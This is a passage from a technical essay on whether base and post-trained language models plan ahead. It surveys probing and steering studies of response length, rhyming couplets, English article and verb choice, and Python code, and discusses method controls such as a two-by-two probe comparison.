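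An extreme case comes from *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), a study of how models choose from a range of whole numbers. All 15 instruction-tuned models spread their choices less evenly than their base versions. In one pair, with 30 numbers to choose from, the base model's most likely choice was 17, with probability 0.178, while the tuned model chose 15 with probability 0.993. For this prompt, a predictor that always guessed 15 would be right 99 percent of the time for the tuned model, while no predictor could be right more than 18 percent of the time for the base model.

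These measurements are mostly about the content of answers, and length could behave differently. Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, separate the two. If N is the length of an answer, Y its text and X the prompt, the total uncertainty is

H(N, Y | X) = H(N | X) + H(Y | N, X),

where H is entropy. The first term on the right is uncertainty about length, and the second is uncertainty about the text once the length is known. They find that fine-tuning generally reduces uncertainty, by an amount that depends heavily on the task. But a model could become much more predictable in what it writes while its answers vary in length as much as before.

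It is hard to find measurements of how much response length varies in a base model and its post-trained version on the same prompts. The ceiling for length is probably lower in many base models, but the size of the difference is unknown, and the figures of 60 and 150 in the example are only illustrative.

### Other differences between checkpoints

Researchers usually prompt base models with worked examples and fine-tuned models with a chat message, and this difference matters more in some layers than in others. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) compares the base and instruct versions of Gemma-2-9B. Their activations were similar throughout the network when they read web text, but much less similar in later layers when they read instructions. The size of the difference between two checkpoints therefore depends on the kind of prompt.

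The prompt also affects how much the answers vary. Yang and colleagues found that a base model's branching factor dropped quickly when they started its answer with a few words in the style of a post-trained model. Worked examples might have a similar effect. If so, the choice of examples would change the ceiling as well as the activations.

*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) shows how to control part of this. The main experiment used the sentence "I believe the answer is", followed by an option. A base model may not have learned that "I" refers to a user, so the researchers replaced the sentence with one that had no pronouns, and gave the instruction-tuned model the same wording. The two prompts then differed only in the chat template, the set of markers that separates the user's turn from the model's.

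Post-training teaches a model to end its turn after answering. A base model prompted with four answered questions and a fifth unanswered one may answer the fifth and then generate a sixth question. If researchers count all of this text, the length label partly measures how many extra questions the model generates, but if they cut the text at the next question, they have chosen the stopping point themselves.

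Length limits create a related problem. Merzouk and colleagues discarded answers that had not ended after 1,024 tokens, which removed under 0.5 percent of Llama's answers on GSM8K but 31 to 37.5 percent on OpenThoughts, a set of problems that call for long reasoning. If a base model reached the limit more often than its fine-tuned version, this rule would remove more of its answers, and perhaps answers to different questions. The two probes' scores would then come from different sets of prompts.

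Each probe usually predicts the length of its own model's answers, so the two probes have different tasks, and the range of lengths alone can change a score. On GSM8K, Merzouk and colleagues' probe did about equally well on Llama and Olmo relative to guessing the median length, although its error in tokens was much larger for Olmo. The probe was off by 42.3 tokens for Llama and 80.5 for Olmo, but Olmo's answers also vary more in length from question to question. Guessing the median was off by 58.7 tokens for Llama and 116.2 for Olmo, so the probe's error was 0.72 times the baseline's for Llama and 0.69 times for Olmo.

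Correlation also depends on the range of response lengths. If post-training made the model write much longer answers to some questions and shorter ones to others, the variance between prompts would grow and the ceiling on the correlation would rise. Reinforcement learning that rewards a particular length could cause this most directly.

Post-training can make activations easier to probe even when the labels do not depend on the model's answers. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) compares base and instruct versions of Qwen2.5 at seven sizes, using the same examples, labels and template. At every size, the error of probes for whether a statement is true was 0.60 to 0.87 times as high on the instruct version as on the base version. In similar tests on Olmo 3, most of the gain was already present after supervised fine-tuning.

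The effect varies with the kind of information. *Represented but misread* (2026) studies six model families using probes that predict a text's authorship. At positions within the text, a probe trained on the base model worked almost as well on the post-trained model, and vice versa. At the last position, where the model forms its answer, authorship became harder to decode after post-training in four of the six families. A higher or lower probe score for a response attribute could therefore reflect a general change in how the model represents its input at the probed position.

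### A two-by-two control

Researchers could separate several of these explanations by using each checkpoint's activations to predict the answers of both checkpoints. This requires four probes, one for each combination of activations and answers. A predictor that uses only the prompt text gives a baseline for each set of answers.

The table continues the invented example. The assumed correlation with the prompt averages is 0.8 for probes on both versions and 0.5 for the text-only predictor.

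| Source of the prediction | Base model's answer lengths | Post-trained model's answer lengths |
|---|---|---|
| Base activations | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Post-trained activations | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Text of the prompt only | 0.28 | 0.43 |

The full table shows that the activations of the two versions are equally informative and that the post-trained model's answers are easier to predict. A standard study would report only 0.44 for the base model and 0.69 for the post-trained one, and might conclude that post-training had strengthened lookahead. Within a column, every predictor has the same labels and the same ceiling, so differences between their scores must come from the activations or from how well a probe can read them.

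Other patterns would point to other explanations:

- If the post-trained activations did better in both columns, they would probably be easier to read in general, or contain a better understanding of the question.
- If each version's activations did better on that version's own answers, both would contain information specific to what they were about to write.
- If the post-trained activations were ahead only on the post-trained answers, and the base activations had no advantage on their own, this would be good evidence that post-training had added information about the model's own answers.

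All four probes should use the same prompts and read the activation at the same point. If one format does not suit both models, researchers can repeat the table with worked examples and with chat messages. They should also sample several answers to each prompt to estimate the two ceilings and compare results across columns.

Post-training starts from the base model's weights, so the two versions may compute much of the same information about an answer. A tie within a column would then mean that post-training added nothing the probe could find, but it would not show that either version lacks a plan. The table also does not show whether a model uses the information, and testing that still requires an intervention.

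### Studies that fill part of the table

No study covered here fills in this table for length in a base model and its post-trained version. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) comes closest in design, using one model's activations to predict whether another model will answer a question correctly. The idea is that activations contain both public information, which any model could get from the question, and private information about the model's own state, such as whether it has recalled a fact. Only the private information should make a model's own activations better than another model's at predicting whether it will answer correctly.

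*Would this change your answer?* (2026) applies the same logic to models that predict behaviour in words. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to judge claims about their own behaviour and, in separate runs, about each other's. Training helped each model predict its own behaviour, but the other model learned to predict that behaviour just as well. The training examples were therefore enough to explain the improvement, without assuming that the models had learned to consult their internal states. Both models were post-trained, so the result doesn't address the effect of post-training, but it shows why the comparison with another model's answers is necessary.

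The study of Gemma-3-27B's choices, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, fills one column for a base model and its post-trained version. The post-trained model chose between pairs of tasks, and from these choices the researcher calculated a score for how strongly it preferred each of 10,000 tasks. Linear probes then predicted the scores for topics that were not in their training data:

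| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the post-trained model's preferences |
|---|---|
| Post-trained activations | 0.82 |
| Base activations | 0.63 |
| Separate model's summary of the text | 0.35 |

All three predictors had the same labels, so a difference in ceilings cannot explain the gap between 0.82 and 0.63. The position of the probe might explain some of it, because the probe on the post-trained model read the marker that opens the model's turn, while the one on the base model read the last token of the prompt. The post-trained activations might also be easier to read in general. To test that, the researcher would need to add the missing column, with the base model's own choices as labels.

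The base model's activations predicted the choices of a model that developers had yet to create from it, and did so much better than the summary of the text. The base model could not have been planning those choices, so it must have represented features of the tasks, such as subject or difficulty, that later mattered to the post-trained model. A base model's activations could predict answer length in the same way, so beating a simple text-based predictor is not enough to show that the model has represented its own answer.

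## Rhyme targets in base and post-trained models

Rhyme is a more definite planning target than response length. The first line of a couplet determines the sound that should end the second, but not which word will end it or what will come before that word. Researchers can replace the model's internal representation of one rhyme with that of another, then check whether the line ends differently and whether the words before the ending change to fit it. Base models can attempt the task too, because their pretraining data includes couplets.

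### The carrot couplet

Lindsey and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic assistant model, the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It could have improvised, writing most of the line before looking for a word to rhyme with "grab it", but with that approach there may be no rhyming word that fits the end of the line.

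The researchers found features for "rabbit" and "habit" already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model became more likely to end on another rhyme, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". The words before the ending also changed, from "like a starving", which suits an animal, to "a powerful", which suits an abstract noun. Adding a feature for "green" could make the model end the line with "green", which doesn't rhyme. In 25 randomly chosen poems, adding the feature for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break produced a line ending in that word 70 percent of the time.

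This is good evidence of both forward and backward planning in some poems. Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their tool missed some or because the model does not always plan. But Claude 3.5 Haiku is a post-trained assistant with private weights, so its couplets cannot show whether the planning came from pretraining or from later training.

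### The same test in eleven pairs of models

Maar and colleagues devised a simpler experiment for open models and ran it on 23 models from the Gemma2, Gemma3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. These are 11 pairs of base and post-trained versions, plus the post-trained Qwen3 32B, which has no open base version.

The researchers chose ten rhyme families, groups of words that end in the same sound, such as "king" and "ring". Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 105 first lines for each family, of which 85 were used to compute steering vectors and 20 were kept for testing. To steer from one rhyme to another, the researchers took the average activation for lines with the new rhyme, subtracted the average for lines with the old one, and multiplied the difference by 1.5. They added this vector at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the line break after it, and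 chose the layer and position where it worked best. Each model then completed every test line 50 times, producing 1,000 second lines per rhyme family.

Every prompt was "A rhyming couplet:" followed by a first line. In the sample outputs, the post-trained Gemma2 9B continues the verse directly and then adds remarks such as an offer to write more. The base and post-trained versions of each model therefore seem to have received the same text, so a difference in prompts is unlikely to explain the results, though it might in Dong and colleagues' study.

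The main measures are how often the second line rhymes, how often it uses the new rhyme under steering, and how often the model regenerates a suitable ending. In the regeneration test, the model is given only its own second line, with the final word removed, and completes it. The chance level is how often words from the other rhyme families appear.

| Measure | Base versions | Post-trained versions |
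|---|---|---|
| Rhyming without steering | Less often | More often |
| Taking the new rhyme under steering | About as often as the model normally rhymes, except in Gemma3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B | About as often as the model normally rhymes |
| Regenerating the rhyme without the first line | Above chance in every model | Above chance in every model, and generally higher |
| Steering at the last word | Works | Works |
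| Steering at the line break | Strong only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B | Strong only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B |

Post-training made models rhyme much more often. The post-trained Gemma3 1B rhymed more often than the base Llama and Qwen models, which have up to 14 billion parameters, and slightly more often than the post-trained Qwen3 8B. Tokenization cannot explain the gap between base and post-trained versions, because models in the same family split words the same way. The starting vectors of rhyming words were also about as similar in base models as in post-trained ones.

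Steering also changed the words before the rhyme. After a first line ending in "wing", Gemma2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards words like "night", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". In the regeneration test, the models supplied the new rhyme for steered lines about as often as they supplied the original rhyme for unsteered ones. The earlier words in steered lines therefore set up the new rhyme about as well as those in ordinary lines set up theirs.

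The steered lines also help to rule out the possibility that the rhyme word is suggested by meaning rather than sound. For example, a first line ending in "fright" may lead to a second line about darkness, which then suggests "night". Steering leaves the first line and its subject unchanged, yet the new rhyme still becomes easier to regenerate. Some meaning could remain in the steering vector, since many words that rhyme with "night" are about light and dark, but the effect held across rhyme families in Gemma3 27B, the only model for which the paper reports results by family.

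### The line break in base models

The last row of the table is the most informative about the origin of lookahead, because an effect at the line break is better evidence of a plan than one at the rhyme word. In Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B, a rhyme signal at the line break affects later positions in both the base and post-trained versions. Pretraining alone can therefore produce this arrangement, which Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude, at least for the choice of rhyme.

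Maar and colleagues have some evidence that Gemma2 9B normally produces the kind of signal that steering inserts at the line break. One of its sparse autoencoder features responds to words that rhyme with "night". In 100 couplets with that rhyme, the feature was also active at the line break after the first line, where the model still needs a rhyme, but not after the second, where it doesn't. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B responded to the rhyming words but not to the line break, and steering that model at the line break doesn't work well. The researchers don't compare the feature between the base and post-trained versions of Gemma2 9B, which would be a useful test.

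In the post-trained version, two attention heads (the parts of a layer that copy information from one position to another) carry most of the information about the rhyme. In one example, the model was about to end a line with "every trick", and steering made it favour "sun and rain". Replacing only the outputs of these two heads with their outputs under steering reproduced 89 percent of the change in preference. In four such examples, the figure ranged from 59 to 93 percent. The heads attend to the last word of the first line and the line break throughout the second line, but they affect the choice of words at only a few positions, usually near the end.

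At the line break, the model mostly represents a sound rather than a particular word. In another experiment, the researchers gave two models a first line ending in "tight" and steered at the line break towards either "night" or "light". This changed the probability of the chosen word by at most 20 percent in Gemma2 9B and 50 percent in Gemma3 27B, a smaller effect than steering between rhyme families. The "rabbit" features in Claude seem to be more specific, and Maar and colleagues suggest that planning for particular words may emerge in larger models.

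### Where the rhyme information is, and where it is used

Ma and Rui tested both whether models contain rhyme information and whether they use it, across 14 sizes of Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3, from 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. As a control, they first used linear probes on ordinary text from the Pile to predict tokens that the model would generate later. Accuracy fell steadily with distance. Eight tokens ahead, the probes did no better than guesses based on word frequency at any layer of the three models in this control.

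In couplets, the rhyming word came an average of eight tokens after the line break, and probes at the line break predicted it far better than control probes predicted the eighth token ahead in ordinary text. Models therefore do not routinely carry readable information about the eighth token ahead. But this control does not show that the probe found a plan, because a rhyme is usually more tightly constrained than the eighth token ahead in ordinary text. For example, a predictor that knew only the word "fright" could also guess "night".

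Ma and Rui also measured how much better the probe did at the line break than one token later in each model. In Gemma-3, the largest gap at any layer rose from 0.11 in the 1-billion-parameter model to 0.38 in the 27-billion-parameter model. The largest Qwen3 model and the largest Llama-3 model had a clear gap, but models in those families with up to 8 billion parameters did not. Rhyme information is therefore more concentrated at the line break in larger models.

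To test whether models use this information, they patched in activations from prompts with a different rhyme and counted how many second lines used that rhyme. The table shows the results of replacing the activations at one position in all layers at once.

| Model | New rhyme after a swap at the rhyme word | New rhyme after a swap at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
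| Gemma-3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3 8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3-27B responded strongly to a swap at the line break. The other models did not exceed 7 percent there. Even the smallest Qwen3 reached that figure, although it hardly responds to a swap of the rhyme word itself, so the 7 percent may be accidental rhymes. Probes can find rhyme information at the line break in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, but that information has almost no effect on the ending.

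Swapping one layer at a time showed how the information moves through Gemma-3-27B. A swap at the rhyme word works in the early layers and largely stops working around layer 30. At about the same depth, a swap at the line break begins to work, and at layer 33 it redirects 63 percent of second lines. The 95 percent interval is wide, from 48 to 78 percent, because the test used only five pairs of prompts and their results varied from 40 to 90 percent. Steering with a larger set of prompts gave the same pattern, and steering between layers 30 and 40 switched 85 to 95 percent of lines to the new rhyme.

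A small group of attention heads carries information about the rhyme to the line break. Ma and Rui ranked heads by how strongly they attended from the line break to the rhyme word. Replacing the outputs of the top three had almost no effect, but replacing the top five redirected 46 percent of second lines. A stricter test, which changed only what these heads read from the rhyme word, redirected 57 percent of lines, or 90 percent of the effect of replacing the whole activation at the best layer. Intervening on randomly chosen heads redirected none.

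Ma and Rui do not state whether their models were base or post-trained. Qwen3-32B must have been post-trained, because it has no open base version, but the other models' names do not show which version was used. This uncertainty matters little for Gemma-3-27B, since Maar and colleagues could steer both versions at the line break. However, it means that the improvement in probe scores with model size cannot be attributed to pretraining alone.

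The swap results also concern only the end of the line. The example prompts already contain the opening of the second line, such as "and hoped that", and the score depends on the final word. Gemma-3-27B uses the line break to choose its rhyme, but this experiment does not show whether the rhyme affects the rest of the line.

### Late rhymes in Qwen3

Hanna and Ameisen tested that directly in post-trained Qwen3 models. They compared base and post-trained versions only on grammar tasks, so their couplet results cannot show what post-training changed. Those results do show how a model can rhyme fairly well with little preparation.

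Qwen3-32B wrote 985 first lines on 43 topics, from animals to the passage of time, and each model then wrote the next line. The 14-billion-parameter model produced a full rhyme about 60 percent of the time. The figure rises to about 80 percent when looser rhymes that match only in the vowel, such as "craze" and "page", are included.

They then traced which features led to the rhyming word. The larger models show little sign of a plan at the start of the second line. Near the end of that line, features that detect an approaching line ending become active. These cause the model to attend back to the end of the first line, where other features represent the line ending and its sound. The sound features then become active in the second line and promote a rhyming word.

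Interventions support this account. When Hanna and Ameisen strengthened the features for an approaching line end too early, all but the smallest model rhymed more than two tokens ahead of time. Some lines rhymed repeatedly, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". Suppressing the features that mark the end of the first line made those models rhyme less than 20 percent of the time on couplets they had previously rhymed.

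To test for planning, the researchers suppressed the features for the original sound at the end of the first line and strengthened those for another sound. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models then used the new rhyme about 40 percent of the time. The words between the two line endings also changed more than they would have through random sampling, but those changes did not necessarily prepare for the new rhyme.

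Hanna and Ameisen therefore removed the last word from each original and steered line, and had the model complete both while still steering it towards the new rhyme. If the remaining words in the steered line had set up that rhyme, the model should have produced it more often after that line. But those words did little to make the new rhyme more likely. The model produced it about equally often after either line, and when they turned the steering off, it returned to the original rhyme nearly 60 percent of the time even after a steered line.

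The 14-billion-parameter model sometimes prepared for a word a shorter distance ahead. In a small minority of couplets, a feature for a word such as "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". Strengthening such features in ordinary stories sometimes produced phrases that suited the word, such as "a recurring dream". Even in this model, only about 10 percent of steered outputs contained the word, remained coherent and changed the preceding words to fit it.

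### Why the studies seem to disagree

Maar and colleagues conclude that every model they tested plans. But Ma and Rui find a causal role for the line break in only one model, and Hanna and Ameisen find little backward planning in any Qwen3 model. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as planning.

The experiments agree closely that changing Qwen3's activation at the end of the first line changes the ending, while changing it at the line break has almost no effect. Maar and colleagues treat the first result as evidence of forward planning. Ma and Rui say that such a model "conditions on" the rhyme word, and do not treat the end of the first line as a planning site. The late lookup that Hanna and Ameisen traced fits this more cautious description, because the supposed plan may be only the sound of the first line's last word, stored at that word and retrieved when the rhyme is produced.

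The disagreement about backward planning is more substantial, but the two tests require different amounts of preparation. The regeneration test removes the first line and uses no steering, so even a weak hint in the remaining words can raise the rate of the rhyme above chance. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and continued steering, which already pushed the model strongly towards the new rhyme. Their test could detect preparation in the second line's words only if those words added to that push. Qwen3 could pass the first test and fail the second if its lines contain only slight preparation, perhaps just "in the" before "night".

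The steering methods also differ. An average difference between activations includes everything that reliably distinguishes two rhymes at that position. Hanna and Ameisen selected features using a rule that they say misses many of the relevant ones. Their steering may therefore have left part of the original rhyme in place, which would make the surrounding words harder to change.

Two results for the same model, Gemma3 27B, are probably compatible, although they look inconsistent. Ma and Rui describe a handoff, after which the line break is the main source of the rhyme. When Maar and colleagues prevented later positions from attending to the line break, the model still rhymed and prepared for its rhymes well. It did badly only when they also blocked attention to the rhyme word, although its regeneration scores were highest with both available. The model probably reads the rhyme mainly from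 the line break and uses the rhyme word if the line break is unavailable. Swapping in a conflicting rhyme at the line break would then have a large effect, while blocking access to the line break would have a small one.

Model size cannot explain why the line break matters in Gemma2 9B but not in Gemma-3-12B or Llama-3.1-70B. Post-training is also an unlikely explanation, because the effect appears in both the base and post-trained versions of Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B, and is weak in both versions of the other models that Maar and colleagues tested. The cause is more likely something in the architecture or pretraining of particular models, but none of these experiments identifies it.

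### More planning, or a firmer commitment to rhyme

Maar and colleagues suggest that post-training may boost planning, since post-trained models rhyme more often and generally score higher on the study's measures. A simpler possibility is that post-trained models score higher because they aim for a rhyme more often, even if they prepare for each rhyme no better than base models do. A base model given "A rhyming couplet:" and a first line has to allow for many kinds of document, including ones where the next line doesn't rhyme or the text turns to commentary. A post-trained model is more likely to treat the same words as a request.

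An invented example shows how far this could go. Suppose that a model aims for a rhyme in a share *w* of its second lines. When it does, the regeneration test recovers the rhyme 45 percent of the time. When it does not, the test succeeds 5 percent of the time by chance. The overall regeneration rate is then

0.45*w* + 0.05(1 − *w*).

Suppose that partway through a line the model must choose between two words that lead to different rhymes. If it has a target rhyme, it gives the word that leads to that rhyme a probability of 0.9. Otherwise it gives each word 0.5. Its actual prediction is a mixture of the two, weighted by *w*. One of Maar and colleagues' measures counts the tokens where steering changes the prediction by a KL divergence (a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities) of more than 1.

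| | Base, *w* = 0.5 | Post-trained, *w* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Regeneration rate | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Probability of the word for the original rhyme | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| The same probability under steering | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| KL divergence | 0.34 | 1.31 |

The post-trained model scores higher on both measures, and only its score on the second passes the threshold. However, when the models target a rhyme, both prepare for it in the same way.

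Several of the actual results fit this explanation. In most models, both base and post-trained, steering produced the new rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymed, as expected if steering replaced the target in the lines that had one. Post-training also seems to leave the position of the rhyme information unchanged, since the line break matters in both the base and post-trained versions of a model or in neither. The success of the post-trained Gemma3 1B against much larger base models is easier to explain by a stronger tendency to rhyme than by longer lookahead in such a small network.

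Post-trained models do seem to have such a tendency. An essay on *mode collapse*, the narrowing of a model's outputs after instruction tuning, describes models that refuse to write unrhymed poetry and push unrhymed inputs towards rhyme. Narrowing could also raise regeneration scores because a post-trained model that favours a few stock phrases will often complete its own lines with the same words, whether or not the rhyme guided the original wording.

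The base versions of Gemma3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B are harder to explain in this way. Under steering, they rhymed with the new target much less often than they normally rhymed, but their post-trained versions did not show this gap. Post-training may have made the rhyme signal clearer or taught these small models to use it more consistently. The steering vectors could also have been ineffective, since Maar and colleagues found, using Gemma3 models, that weaker models need more examples to produce an effective vector.

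Across all the data, a model or prompt that scores high on one measure tends to score high on the others. When Maar and colleagues kept only cases where the model rhymed reliably, these correlations weakened, especially for measures of how early in the line steering takes effect. Some of the agreement between the measures therefore probably comes from how often each model rhymes. The researchers also saw examples in which a rhyming word came too soon, before the line would naturally end, so an earlier effect is not always a sign of better planning.

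Researchers could separate the two explanations by starting the prompt with several finished couplets, which would make the base model more likely to rhyme. A gap that remained would be better evidence of a change in planning. They could also compare regeneration rates only among couplets that rhyme. This would remove the lines in which the base model never attempted a rhyme, but the comparison is imperfect because lines that happen to prepare well for a rhyme are more likely to end in one.

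A third model could complete the lines from both versions, so that neither version benefited from familiarity with its own phrases. Maar and colleagues have published the couplets their models wrote, so other researchers could make these last two comparisons without rerunning the steering experiments.

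## Planning for grammar and code in base and post-trained models

A model that completes "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant" has to prepare for the noun only one step early, when it chooses "an". Pretraining text contains many such cases, so learning to do this helps a base model predict that text. Code can require preparation further ahead, because an early line of a program may make sense only in view of a later one.

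### Choosing "an" before "accountant"

Even without post-training, GPT-2 Large can to some extent choose between "a" and "an" to suit the noun that would come next. *We found an neuron in GPT-2* tested the model on a text in which someone picks a pear from a pear tree, then climbs an apple tree and picks something the text doesn't name. The model gave "an" a probability of 64 percent as the word after "picked". When a lemon tree replaced the apple tree, "a" was more likely than "an". Copying the activation of one neuron from the apple text into the lemon text restored half of the difference between the model's scores for the two articles.

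However, the model predicted "an" far too rarely. In about 10 million tokens of varied text, "an" appeared 12,000 times but was the model's top prediction only 1,500 times. Because "a" is much more common, a model that is unsure of the noun does best by guessing "a", so cases that require "an" test planning better. The apple example was also fairly easy because the prompt already contained "apple".

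Hanna and Ameisen had post-trained Qwen3 models supply the noun. They wrote 458 descriptions of professions and objects, 105 of which call for "an". Every model got more than 80 percent of the "a" cases right. The models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters chose "a" for everything, and larger ones got more of the "an" cases right. Among the models with up to 14 billion parameters, only the largest got more than 80 percent of the "an" cases right.

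Another task used sentences such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", which should continue with "is 1". Smaller models often wrote the right number after the wrong verb, as in "there are 1 dog". They could work out the number but did not use it to choose the verb. A probe might well find the number in such a model, but the model would still not meet Hanna and Ameisen's condition that a plan must shape the words leading up to its target.

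To see how the larger models choose the right article, the researchers used transcoders, separate networks that imitate part of each layer with features that are easier to interpret. In the accountant example, features for accountants and accounting are active at the word "is". They activate other features that raise the probability of "an".

Hanna and Ameisen then changed the features for the planned noun. Setting them to zero made the 14-billion-parameter model less likely to choose "an" where it had correctly done so. Where a model had wrongly chosen "a", multiplying the features by five made "an" much more likely, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Neither change had much effect on examples that call for "a". Boosting random features did not help, although setting random features to zero occasionally did some harm.

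Most of the noun features' influence passes through the intermediate features. When the researchers changed the noun features but held all the others fixed, the effects were much weaker, and boosting hurt as often as it helped. A direct link from "accountant" to "an", based on how often the two words occur together, therefore can't explain most of the effect. The model might also treat "an accountant" as a single long word, but that explanation is less plausible for "is 1 dog".

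The mechanism did not carry over to every language. In Spanish, where the models had to choose between "el" and "la", none chose "la" in more than 60 percent of the cases that required it. Few features for the coming noun were active, and changing them had little effect. Results were stronger in a small test with ten Chinese sentences. Chinese puts a measure word between a number and a noun, and replacing the noun features with those from another sentence produced the expected measure word up to 52 percent of the time.

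### Base models on the same tasks

These circuits all come from post-trained models, but Hanna and Ameisen also ran the two English tasks on the base versions of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The results went in opposite directions:

| Task | More common form | Less common form |
|---|---|---|
| "A" or "an" | Base and post-trained models about equal | Base models slightly better from 1.7 billion parameters upwards |
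| "Is" or "are" | Both good | Post-trained models much better, and only they reach high accuracy |

The ability to choose "an" therefore cannot come from post-training, which may even have weakened it a little. The base models probably use much the same mechanism as the post-trained models, which started from their weights. The scores alone cannot confirm this, and the researchers did not trace circuits or change features in the base models.

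Hanna and Ameisen attribute the split to training data, since the article task resembles ordinary text, while the sentences about dogs involve arithmetic, which instruction tuning emphasises. But better arithmetic cannot be the whole explanation, because the base models also gave the right number after the wrong verb. The post-trained models were better at using that number to choose the verb, which is consistent with stronger backward planning.

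The prompts also differed, because only the post-trained models were instructed to repeat the sentence before finishing it. The sentence therefore appeared twice in their context before they produced the verb. Hanna and Ameisen report that removing the instruction made little difference, which suggests that the prompt is not the main cause.

### Changing the answer to a question

Maar and colleagues intervened on base models. They used the same 23 models as in their rhyme experiments and paired nouns that take different articles, such as "elephant" and "whale". They built the steering vectors in the same way, from 13 questions that suggest each noun as the answer. They then added the vectors at a single token near the end of a new question, before the model began its answer.

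In all 23 models, steering towards a noun that begins with a consonant made "a" more common and "an" less common, and steering towards one that begins with a vowel did the reverse. Base models can therefore carry information from the question that affects both the article and the noun. But when a question strongly suggested one noun, models steered towards the other noun used it much less often than when the question itself called for it.

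This is weaker evidence of a plan than the Qwen3 experiments provide, because the steering vector may encode more than the noun. If the model has already begun to favour "an", the vector may change the article directly rather than through the noun. To rule this out, researchers would have to change only the noun's representation, as Hanna and Ameisen tried to do.

Maar and colleagues also used neutral questions that suit both nouns, such as "What large mammal is endangered?" On these questions, steering changed the answers of post-trained models more than those of base models, and the researchers suggest that instruction tuning boosts planning. But narrower outputs could again explain the difference. A post-trained model that usually names only one or two animals would be easier to switch from one answer to another, even if it was no better at preparing for the noun. On questions that strongly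 suggested one noun, base and post-trained models did not clearly differ.

In a smaller experiment, Maar and colleagues asked Gemma3 27B questions such as how many keys are left if four of seven are lost. The answer began "Now there", so the model had to choose "is" or "are" before the number. On the keys question, steering towards an answer of one made the model write "is" 93 percent of the time and "1" 58 percent of the time. When the researchers instead typed "is" into the prompt, the model never wrote "1", so the steering must have affected the number in some way other than through the verb.

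That question was unusually easy to steer. Across all the questions whose answer was three, steering produced "is" 9.4 percent of the time and "1" 9.0 percent of the time. Steering in the other direction changed "is" to "are" in 52.8 percent of cases but never changed the answer from one to three. In those cases, the vector seems to have affected the verb without replacing the number, so a change in the earlier word does not always mean the plan has changed.

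Both studies also find that models use different circuits for these tasks than for rhyme. Post-training may therefore improve one kind of planning without improving others, so planning in programming tasks has to be tested separately.

### A search for plans in code

Nainani and colleagues compared planning in the base and post-trained versions of Gemma-2-2B. Their definition requires a feature that promotes a later token and, when suppressed, changes both the words in between and the target. Testing every feature in this way would be too slow. With 26 layers, 16,384 features per layer and a text of 100 tokens, there are about 43 million combinations. They therefore narrowed the search in stages:

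1. For each token the model is about to write, find a small set of features that can largely reproduce the prediction when all other features are zero. This leaves 20,000 to 30,000 combinations.
2. Keep the features that promote a token appearing later in the output. Group those at the same layer and position that promote the same token, which gives groups of about 50.
3. Suppress each group and let the model write on. If the next token and the words in between change, the later token disappears and the text still makes sense, the group is a candidate for planning.
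4. Work backwards through the text to find the earliest feature that still has this effect.
5. For the remaining features, repeat the test just before the target. A feature that matters only there counts as improvisation.

The researchers set aside cases where the target was already in the prompt or where suppression produced nonsense.

The researchers first gave the post-trained model the carrot couplet that Claude 3.5 Haiku had completed with a planned "rabbit". Gemma wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No feature met both conditions at any earlier word, and the features for "habit" affected the output only at the end. Other features represented sounds and the idea of having to do something, as in "had to grab". The researchers conclude that the model improvised by combining these cues late in the line, which the odd phrase "a crunchy habit" also suggests.

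The result is stronger evidence against a plan for the word "habit" than against a plan for its sound, because a feature for a sound may not promote any one word strongly enough to pass the search's second stage. Maar and colleagues found that the models they could steer at the line break mostly represented a sound there, so the search could have missed a similar plan in Gemma-2-2B.

For code, Nainani and colleagues used Mostly Basic Programming Problems, a set of short Python tasks with tests that check the answer. They took the first 60 problems that the post-trained model solved and could classify 24 of them as planned or improvised. They then gave the same problems to the base model:

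| Problems | Solved by the post-trained model | Solved by the base model |
|---|---|---|
| 13 planned | 13 | 7 |
| 11 improvised | 11 | 11 |

The labels describe what the post-trained model did. They simplify its behavior, because the researchers found that the model could switch between planning and improvising from one token to the next. The paper does not explain how they turned these shifting labels into one label for a whole program.

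They ran the search on the base model for the 13 planned problems and found planning "in many cases", though they do not give a number. They conclude that instruction tuning refines planning but does not create it, and illustrate the difference with two problems.

### A competing plan and a wrong target

One problem is to compute the nth tetrahedral number, the number of balls in a triangular pyramid with n layers. The formula is n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6. Just before the post-trained model wrote the opening bracket, some of its features were already promoting the "2" in n + 2. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model instead called the function again for n − 1 and added 1, which gives the wrong answer.

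In the base model, some features promoted the same "2", but others promoted a minus sign. The model wrote 1 + 2(n − 1), which gives 9 for the fifth tetrahedral number instead of 35. Suppressing the minus-sign features made it write the correct formula.

The base model could produce the right formula without further training once the researchers blocked the wrong one. This is the study's best evidence that tuning helped the model choose between options it already had. But the wrong formula needs a minus sign, so blocking that sign might have pushed the model to its next choice even if it had no plan for either formula. A useful control would suppress other tokens in wrong answers and count how often the model then found the right answer.

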